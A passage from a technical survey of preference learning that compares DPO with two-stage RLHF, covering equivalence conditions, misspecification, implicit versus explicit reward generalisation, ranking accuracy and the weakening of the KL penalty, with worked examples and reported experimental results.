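Some disagreements arise because annotators judge by different criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers can collect separate labels for each criterion and decide how to balance them themselves. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents an algorithm that maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds.

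Suppose a detailed answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a cautious answer scores 1 for both. If average safety must be at least 0.7, the model can give the detailed answer at most 30% of the time, so average helpfulness is at most 1.3. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces that maximum to 1.1. The approach makes the trade-off visible, but it requires labels for every objective, and someone has to choose the thresholds. It also does not help when people disagree about what counts as harmful.

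### Conditioning on the user

A model can serve opposing groups better if it has information about the user. The simplest way to provide this is to add it to the prompt in each training pair, so that the model learns a different policy for each kind of user. In the example with gaps of 2 and −4, giving each group its preferred answer produces an average value of $0.6\times2 + 0.4\times4 = 2.8$, compared with at most 1.6 for a single policy for everyone.

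This works only if the training pairs contain the answers that people disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely in every country. For example, some people preferred religious and traditional answers, while others preferred secular ones. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In sets of four answers sampled independently from one model, a traditional answer appeared on average only 15% of the time.

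The team then used DPO and other methods to train Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters towards one set of values at a time. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the original ones only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values. Training on these answers raised win rates to around 70% to 90%.

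GPT-4o simulated these groups by choosing the preferred answers according to the target values, and it also judged the results. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it does not show that real users would prefer the trained models. The team has since collected a dataset that could be used to test this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, and at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. A developer who wants to serve a new user in this way needs either some of that person's own choices or a reliable guess about their group.

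## Is DPO equivalent to training with a reward model?

Most of the failures described so far also affect RLHF, because its reward model fits the same formula to the same labels. DPO has faults of its own only where the two methods produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the methods share an optimum under ideal conditions, and later work examines what happens when those conditions fail.

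### When the two methods agree

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution over answers, the comparisons connect all the answers that the reference model might give, and the number of labels is unlimited. RLHF must also learn the true reward and then find the best policy for it.

DPO and RLHF can produce the same policy even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model and the policy can both give every answer any score, they minimise the same logistic loss on the same comparisons. They therefore arrive at the same scores up to a shift per prompt, even if those scores fit people's preferences badly. With the balanced cycle of A, B and C, for example, DPO and RLHF both return the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) also note in *A General Theoretical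 Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the agreement extends beyond Bradley-Terry preferences. Only the stronger claim, that the shared policy is the best one for people's true reward, depends on the Bradley-Terry model.

Missing comparisons and scarce labels, both covered in later sections, can still lead DPO and RLHF to different policies. Azar and colleagues argue that when unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, an explicit reward model usually learns a finite one, which keeps the RLHF policy closer to the reference model.

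That leaves the policy's ability to represent any distribution, which no real language model has.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Write $\mathcal R$ for the set of implicit rewards that a policy can produce with some setting of its parameters. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited labels from a true reward $r^*$, DPO selects

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\ \Big\|\ \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

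where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times that annotators compared $y$ with $y'$. This is the weighted fit that Pukdee and colleagues described for Bradley-Terry training, restricted to the rewards that the policy can express. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto $\mathcal R$, and if $\mathcal R$ does not contain it, the comparison counts decide which errors DPO makes.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference model has $t=0$, so each answer starts with a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1. Raising $t$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of $t$ makes both A and B more likely than C.

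The implicit reward of A minus that of C is $\beta t$, and the true gap is 1, so comparisons of A with C pull $\beta t$ towards 1. Comparisons of A with B pull it towards −0.5, and comparisons of B with C pull it towards −2. The optimal $\beta t$ is a compromise between these three targets. The next table gives the optimum at $\beta=1$ for different datasets, together with the RLHF optimum for the same set of policies.

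| Training | t | Probability of A | Probability of B, the best answer | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, A with C 13 times as common as each other pair | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, only A with C | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
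| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as those of each other pair, DPO makes the best answer less likely and lowers the expected reward. The only noise in the labels is the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, and 88% of the comparisons of B with C favour B. The reference model also gives every answer a substantial probability, so poor coverage does not explain this result.

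Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large $\beta$, where a linear approximation of the implicit reward is accurate. But in this example the reward gaps are exactly linear in $t$, so the reversal happens at every $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the dataset in the third row gives $t\approx5$, and the DPO policy answers A 99% of the time, whereas the RLHF policy would answer B almost every time.

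Balancing the comparisons does not always help. Suppose the reference model has $t=2$, with probabilities of 87% for A, 2% for B and 12% for C. If the pairs are equally common and $\beta=1$, DPO lowers $t$ to 1.57. B's probability rises to 3%, but most of A's lost probability goes to C, the worst answer. The expected reward therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

A model with one parameter can show what is possible but not how often it happens. Real language models are far more flexible, but the comparison counts in their training data are also very uneven, because most datasets compare an answer with only one other.

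### The RLHF solution and AuxDPO

If RLHF has learned the true reward, its optimal policy cannot have a lower expected reward than the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so a different policy can be optimal only if it increases expected reward by at least as much as its KL penalty.

For large $\beta$, Gopalan and colleagues show that the second stage of RLHF amounts to a single step from the reference parameters $\theta_0$:

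$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r^*(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

The average is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy. In the example, the average is $(1-2+0)/3=-\tfrac13$ and $F$ is $\tfrac23$, so $t\approx-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. At $\beta=5$ this gives $t=-0.10$, close to the exact optimum of −0.11, but at $\beta=1$ it gives −0.5, half the exact value. The formula weights answers by how often the reference model gives them and ignores how often annotators compared them.

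AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, tries to reach this solution without a reward model. It adds a free number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each training answer and adjusts these numbers together with the policy. They absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a restriction they could absorb all of it, and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO requires

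$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

Adding such a $\delta$ to the true reward would leave the RLHF step unchanged. In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same $\delta$. With $\beta t=-0.5$ and a $\delta$ of 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, the sums are $-0.5+1.5=1$ for A, $0.5+1.5=2$ for B and 0 for C. These sums equal the true rewards, so the comparison counts no longer matter. At $\beta=1$ the policy gives B a probability of 51% and has an expected reward of 1.20, higher than every DPO result in the table but below the RLHF optimum.

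If a model has more parameters than training answers, generally only $\delta=0$ satisfies the condition, which gives ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models, which the guarantee does not cover, therefore replaces the condition with a penalty computed on one batch of examples at a time and keeps $\delta$ away from zero.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The preference data came either from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, or from other MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the chosen one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss.

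| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The team also measured how often each model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO for all three models, whether they trained on the same kind of data or on UltraFeedback. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, when Llama-3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback and improved by 14.6% on MMLU-Pro with IPO and 12.5% with AuxDPO.

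If misspecification causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues found a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it. However, they did not train any of these models with two-stage RLHF, so the experiments cannot show whether AuxDPO gets close to the RLHF policy. The extra numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing labels that the model would otherwise memorise.

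### When the reward model is the weaker part

The three-answer example assumes that RLHF uses the true reward, but real reward models have limits too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, or the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy. It assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and scores each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

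| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot represent it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| The policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Their example in which RLHF does better uses, in effect, the same one-parameter policy as before, but with true rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. If all pairs are equally common, comparisons of A with C push $t$ up exactly as much as comparisons of B with C push it down. DPO therefore stays at $t=0$ for every $\beta$ and answers C a third of the time. RLHF can move $t$ far in either direction, because a policy that almost always answers A, or almost always answers B, avoids C. At $\beta=0.1$, its expected reward is close to 1, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Shi and colleagues proved that even fresh comparisons from a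 specially designed sampler cannot close this gap.

In the opposite case, the policy can represent any distribution, but the reward model always gives C the average of the scores of A and B. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO doesn't use this reward model and finds the true optimum, a policy that almost never produces C at $\beta=0.1$.

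If both networks are too limited in exactly the same way, DPO and training with a reward model produce the same policy. They fit the same loss with the same set of possible rewards, so they make the same error. If one network is more flexible than the other, the method using it does better in some examples but not in others. According to Shi and colleagues, the result depends on which method learns the better reward, because each method ends up with the best available policy for the reward it has learned.

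Developers often use reward models that are smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite one system that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. This would seem to favour DPO, but they argue that the policy also has a harder task. A reward model reads a finished answer and gives it a score. A policy has to choose one token at a time, so it must anticipate how the rest of the answer could turn out. The ideal adjustment to a token's log-probability depends on

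$$q = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete the answer after that token. Suppose that $\beta=1$, a good ending has a reward of 2 and a bad one has a reward of 0. If the reference model follows a certain first word with a good ending 10% of the time, the word's value $q$ is 0.49. If it does so 90% of the time, the value is 1.91. The policy therefore has to learn the reward and the reference model's habits together, even when the reward itself is simple.

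This matters most when labels are limited. Shi and colleagues studied a constructed task with two-token answers, in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. They proved that a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these rates are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$.

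Reaching the better rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical estimator is only guaranteed a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With the same numbers, this is worse than DPO's rate once there are more than about 2,900 comparisons. The argument about simple rewards is plausible, but the theorem does not show that ordinary reward-model training benefits from this simplicity.

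The team tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last parts. These runs used a version of DPO that collected new comparisons during training. RLHF did better with the true reward and a limited policy, while DPO did better with a limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. DPO also did better when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the more limited of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

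These results agree with the theory, although the models are small by current standards. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's success in the 2023 film-review test to the weak reward model that PPO used. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs that trained on the true reward.

### Must the best policy favour the chosen answer?

Yang and colleagues raise a different objection. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

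$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_c)-r^*(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

The condition means that the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It can fail if the rejected answer is much more likely under the reference model. Suppose the rejected answer is 20 times as likely as the chosen one under that model, the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, so the rejected answer is still about 2.7 times as likely.

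DPO has the same optimum. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-reward answer. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest where the implicit reward gap is also 1, which happens at odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the less popular answer. The derivation replaces a reward gap with a difference of log-ratios, and this step is valid whichever answer is more probable. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra does not need their condition, and that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected answer.

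The disagreement comes from how they prove that the condition is necessary. They start from the RLHF optimum, make the chosen answer slightly more probable and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour this answer. When the 27% of labels that oppose it are included, raising the implicit reward gap from 1 to 1.2 increases the loss from 0.582 to 0.586. The argument also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so if it were valid, it would rule out equivalence in every case, including those where the theorem asserts equivalence.

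The calculation does describe training on a pair with a single label, where DPO has no finite target and keeps raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO differs here from RLHF with the true reward because the pair has no opposing labels, and the difference occurs even when the reference model already favours the chosen answer.

### Errors inherited from the reference model

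The claim about equivalence fails, but Yang and colleagues have identified a risk that affects both methods. A strong error in the reference model can survive preference training. In the example, the average DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.582 while the policy still favours the less popular answer, so a developer who looked only at the loss would wrongly conclude that training had succeeded.

In the example, both DPO and RLHF make the popular answer the most likely one if $\beta$ is below about 0.33. A small $\beta$ also makes the model favour majority preferences more strongly. Developers who want to avoid this can instead improve the reference model before preference training.

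The remaining pull also weakens as DPO corrects a wrong ranking. At $\beta=0.5$, the policy has to raise the implicit reward gap to 1.5 before the two answers are equally likely. A label for the popular answer then has a weight of 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This figure is weak evidence about the role of the reward, because the average reward gap in their calculation was only about 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a gap means that 50.5% of people prefer the chosen answer. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, so they determined the result for nearly every pair. Length probably accounts for much of that spread, since each extra token lowers the probability of an answer. A model can therefore give a good long answer a lower probability than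 a bad short one without being likely to write either.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a positive margin from the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss, so the chosen answer has to beat the rejected one by more. This deliberately changes the objective. In the example, a large enough margin would make the popular answer more likely than the other, which neither DPO nor RLHF would do at that $\beta$. Starting from the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO and 28.9% for DPO.

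The difference was larger when the researchers damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. After preference training on the remaining pairs, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that DPO can recover poorly from a bad starting point, but the comparison included no RLHF runs, so it does not show that RLHF would recover better.

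Another test suggests that CPO's advantage does not come only from correcting the reference model's rankings. The team ran DPO from the undamaged model but treated the reference odds as even whenever they favoured the rejected answer. This removes the negative starting point that Yang and colleagues blame for DPO's failure, yet the length-corrected win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with the same judge.

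## How well does the implicit reward judge new answers?

The theory in the previous section mostly assumed unlimited labels. In practice, implicit and explicit rewards both have to score answers that nobody compared. Researchers test this by counting how often the preferred answer gets the higher reward in new pairs of answers with known preferences.

### Three measures that can disagree

This share is called the reward accuracy. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. A win rate compares the model's own answers with those of another model.

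Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 1 in a million and a bad one 20 in a million. DPO raises the first to 2 in a million and lowers the second to 10 in a million. At $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, so the implicit reward judges the pair correctly. But the bad answer is still five times as likely as the good one, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as an error. The model almost never writes either answer, so the pair hardly affects its win rate.

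Reward accuracy matters because some developers use a model's implicit reward to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. Reward accuracy also shows whether training has moved the policy in the right direction.

### The gap to explicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each one on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The next table shows the reward accuracies, averaged over the three models.

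| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, neither the implicit nor the explicit reward was consistently better. On the other datasets, the explicit reward did better in more than 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward did worse by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

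The other datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so the team also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

In some cases, though, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one. After training on Arena votes, Gemma-2B's implicit reward led by about 1 point on two of the other datasets and scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a test for reward models, against 56.3% for the explicit reward. But after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

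The choice of reward also affected further training. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B write eight answers to each new prompt, and made a new training pair from the highest- and lowest-reward answers. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports a larger gap between public models. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO judged 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size. These models had different training data, which could explain much of the difference.

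### Same training, different reward calculation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed such differences. They started both rewards from the same language model and trained them on the same pairs with the same logistic loss. Only the calculation of the reward differed:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u\cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\sum_k \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

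Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation, a vector that the network computes from the prompt and the whole answer, and $u$ is a vector of trained weights. The implicit reward instead adds up the change in log-probability of each token $y_k$.

Razin and colleagues analysed how training on one pair affects a new answer, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. The explicit reward of the new answer then changes in proportion to $h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_c-h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. Because these representations capture much of a text's meaning, the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually rises too, even if the two share no words.

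The implicit reward depends on an answer's exact words. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with "Yes" (40%), "Sure" (30%), "No" (20%) or "Nope" (10%), and annotators preferred "Yes" to "No". With fixed representations, training directly changes the weights of only those two words. Doubling the weight of "Yes" and halving that of "No" gives the four answers probabilities of about 62%, 23%, 8% and 8%. "Sure" and "Nope" each lose 23% of their original probability, so their implicit rewards are equal and don't indicate which is better. An explicit reward model that represents "Sure" like "Yes" and "Nope" like "No" would rank them correctly.

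Razin and colleagues proved that, with one-token answers and fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training if neither test answer appears in the training data.

The implicit reward's accuracy can fall below 50% on longer answers. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, and a paraphrase of the chosen answer may consist largely of such words. The paraphrase's implicit reward can therefore fall, while that of a paraphrase of the rejected answer rises.

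In a controlled experiment, researchers used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed, then trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward favoured the answer that agreed in only about 2% of pairs.

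With just eight different answers in the training data, this is an extreme case. The team also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, with these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
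| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results support the theory when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward did little better than chance on mathematics pairs from another source. New pairs from UltraFeedback also use new wording, and Razin and colleagues attribute the gap there to this. Lin and colleagues, who tuned each method's settings separately, found a gap of less than 2 points on the same dataset, so the size of the gap probably depends on the models and the training.

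When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. After chat training, it led by 10 points on mathematics and code, but this lead is unexplained and may not be general. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback judged 71.7% correctly with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one.

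### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Some researchers had suggested that the implicit reward does worse because the same model must also learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. The proof shows that an implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta=\beta=0.1$ the factor is 2.7, so a model that was right once in a billion attempts could learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be right less than three times in a billion.

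They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. They trained both rewards on 1,000 networks of ten points, using Pythia-1B. On new networks, the implicit reward recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy and the explicit reward with 98.0%. The model behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the training networks.

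Two other differences between the implicit and explicit rewards did not explain the gap either. The implicit reward uses hidden representations from the middle of an answer, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when the team trained explicit rewards on representations from every position, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

This problem is separate from misspecification, because both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly and still score new ones differently. Razin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward's reliance on wording may also help explain why DPO policies sometimes do worse than RLHF policies. Their experiments measured reward accuracy but did not compare policies trained by the two methods.

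### Does the better answer become more likely?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of public models, which is how often a model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B both scored 42%. Chosen answers are often longer, which lowers their probability, but correcting for length raised the scores only to 54% and 53%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an RLHF model, did no better.

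The theoretically optimal policy would score at least 90% for both DPO models at every $\beta$ considered. This target is probably too high because the calculation treats unanimous votes as near certainty, but the gap between it and the models' actual scores is wide.

Chen and colleagues trace it to the way the loss depends on the reference model. Let $c$ be the log of the rejected answer's probability divided by the chosen answer's, both under the reference model. If $c$ is positive, the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The trained model ranks it correctly only if the implicit reward gap is at least $\beta c$, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

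$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The next table shows what this requires at $\beta=0.1$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

| How many times as likely the rejected answer is under the reference model | c | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.585 |
| About 22,000 | 10 | 0.313 |
| About 5 × 10^21 | 50 | 0.007 |

Values like the one in the last row are common for long answers. In Yang and colleagues' calculation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (see the previous section), these log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. DPO can therefore greatly reduce the loss by widening the gaps on all pairs, without correcting many rankings.

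Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss reached its minimum.

A model with low ranking accuracy may still write good answers. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and in their Pythia runs it eventually rose while the win rate fell.

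### What a low loss guarantees

If the implicit reward ranks a pair in the opposite order to its label, the loss on that pair is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10% of pairs are ranked against their labels. When people disagree, the average loss can't fall that low, so a useful guarantee has to compare the average loss with the lowest possible loss.

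Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard result about the logistic loss to reward accuracy:

$$A^* - A \le \sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}.$$

Here $A$ is the reward accuracy and $L$ the loss on new pairs of the same kind as the training data. $A^*$ and $L^*$ are the best values any predictor could achieve. If $L$ is 0.005 above $L^*$, $A$ is at most 10 percentage points below $A^*$. If $L$ is 0.0005 above $L^*$, $A$ is at most 3.2 points below.

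For the 2-to-1 cycle in the neighbour example, DPO's excess loss is 0.057, which means its accuracy could fall short by up to 34 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 17 points, because DPO assigns equal rewards and so is right half the time, whereas following the majority would be right two thirds of the time. A larger network would not reduce the shortfall.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove an apparently opposite result: a nearly optimal loss guarantees nothing about ranking errors for models that give some pairs of answers almost the same score, as neural networks do with near-synonyms. Suppose everyone prefers one of two similar answers, but the network cannot separate their rewards by more than 0.01, whatever its parameters. Its lowest possible loss on this pair is 0.688. Equal rewards give a loss of 0.693, which is almost as good, even though the model has not learned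 which answer is better.

The two results are compatible because they define the best loss differently. For Wills and colleagues it is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is zero on a unanimous pair, while for Mohri and Zhong it is the lowest loss the given type of model can reach. If the loss stops falling during training, a developer may conclude that the network is close to its own limit, but this alone does not show that it ranks the pairs correctly.

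Misranking two answers that mean nearly the same thing usually does little harm. It is more serious when the network treats two answers as similar but they differ in an important detail, such as the dose of a medicine.

Mohri and Zhong also proved that the guarantee holds again if the model separates the rewards of every pair by a minimum margin. A continuous network can't do this for all inputs if its preference changes with the prompt, because the reward gap must pass through zero. But on a finite set of consistently labelled training pairs, a network that can rank every pair correctly can make every gap large enough.

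Their version of the loss, SA-DPO, requires a larger gap when two answers differ more in meaning. They report better results than DPO and SimPO (a variant without a reference model), and a win rate of 58.5% in direct comparisons of generated answers.

These guarantees cover only how the implicit reward ranks answers. Wills and colleagues point out that a policy with the best possible reward accuracy may still give the worse answer a higher probability, and may not write better answers than before.

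### Perfect training metrics and unchanged behaviour

A model can do well on DPO's training metrics and still not behave as intended. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to use DPO to make versions of their 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, on the first version, the chosen answers were refusals and the rejected ones were harmful answers the model had given. After 153 training steps at $\beta=0.1$, accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100% and the average implicit reward gap was 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four requests from its training data.

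The numbers are less contradictory than they seem. A gap of 1.03 means the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer rose by a factor of $e^{10.3}$, about 30,000. The average implicit reward of the refusals was 0.85, which corresponds to a 5,000-fold rise in probability, but a refusal that started at one in a billion would still be extremely rare. The training metrics also measure the probability of a complete refusal, including later words that matter only if the model has begun to refuse. Menezes and colleagues argue that the first token determines what the model does, and that a small dataset may not overcome a strong tendency to comply.

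The test used only 16 harmful requests, and a model that refuses 17% of such requests would refuse none of 16 about one time in 20. The experiment is good evidence that near-perfect metrics can accompany little or no change in behaviour, but it cannot show how often this happens. The team later trained the second version of the model directly on written refusals, and it refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests. That model had different training data, so the result is not a controlled comparison with DPO.

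*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools. The sign of the implicit reward on the chosen answers was a better guide to the best version than accuracy or the reward gap. In the Portuguese experiment, however, that reward was clearly positive but the behaviour did not change.

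Metrics and behaviour can also improve together. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that received two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning. Accuracy and the reward gap rose during training, and the trained model earned higher rewards than the starting model on all groups of held-out tasks, whether it had one attempt at each task or many.

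## Why can the penalty for leaving the starting model stop working?

The two-stage objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to that model. The DPO loss has no such KL term. Its $\beta$ only multiplies the log-ratios, and it can keep the policy close to the reference model only if the labels imply a finite reward gap and the data include the answers the policy might drift towards. Many preference datasets meet neither condition.

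### One-sided labels

If every label on a pair favours the same answer, the observed preference rate is 100%, and the Bradley-Terry model can match it only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the gap divided by $\beta$, so an infinite gap sends the rejected answer's probability to zero however large $\beta$ is. Azar and colleagues point out that the penalty already weakens as preferences approach unanimity.

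Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree, because most pairs have few labels. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer the first answer.

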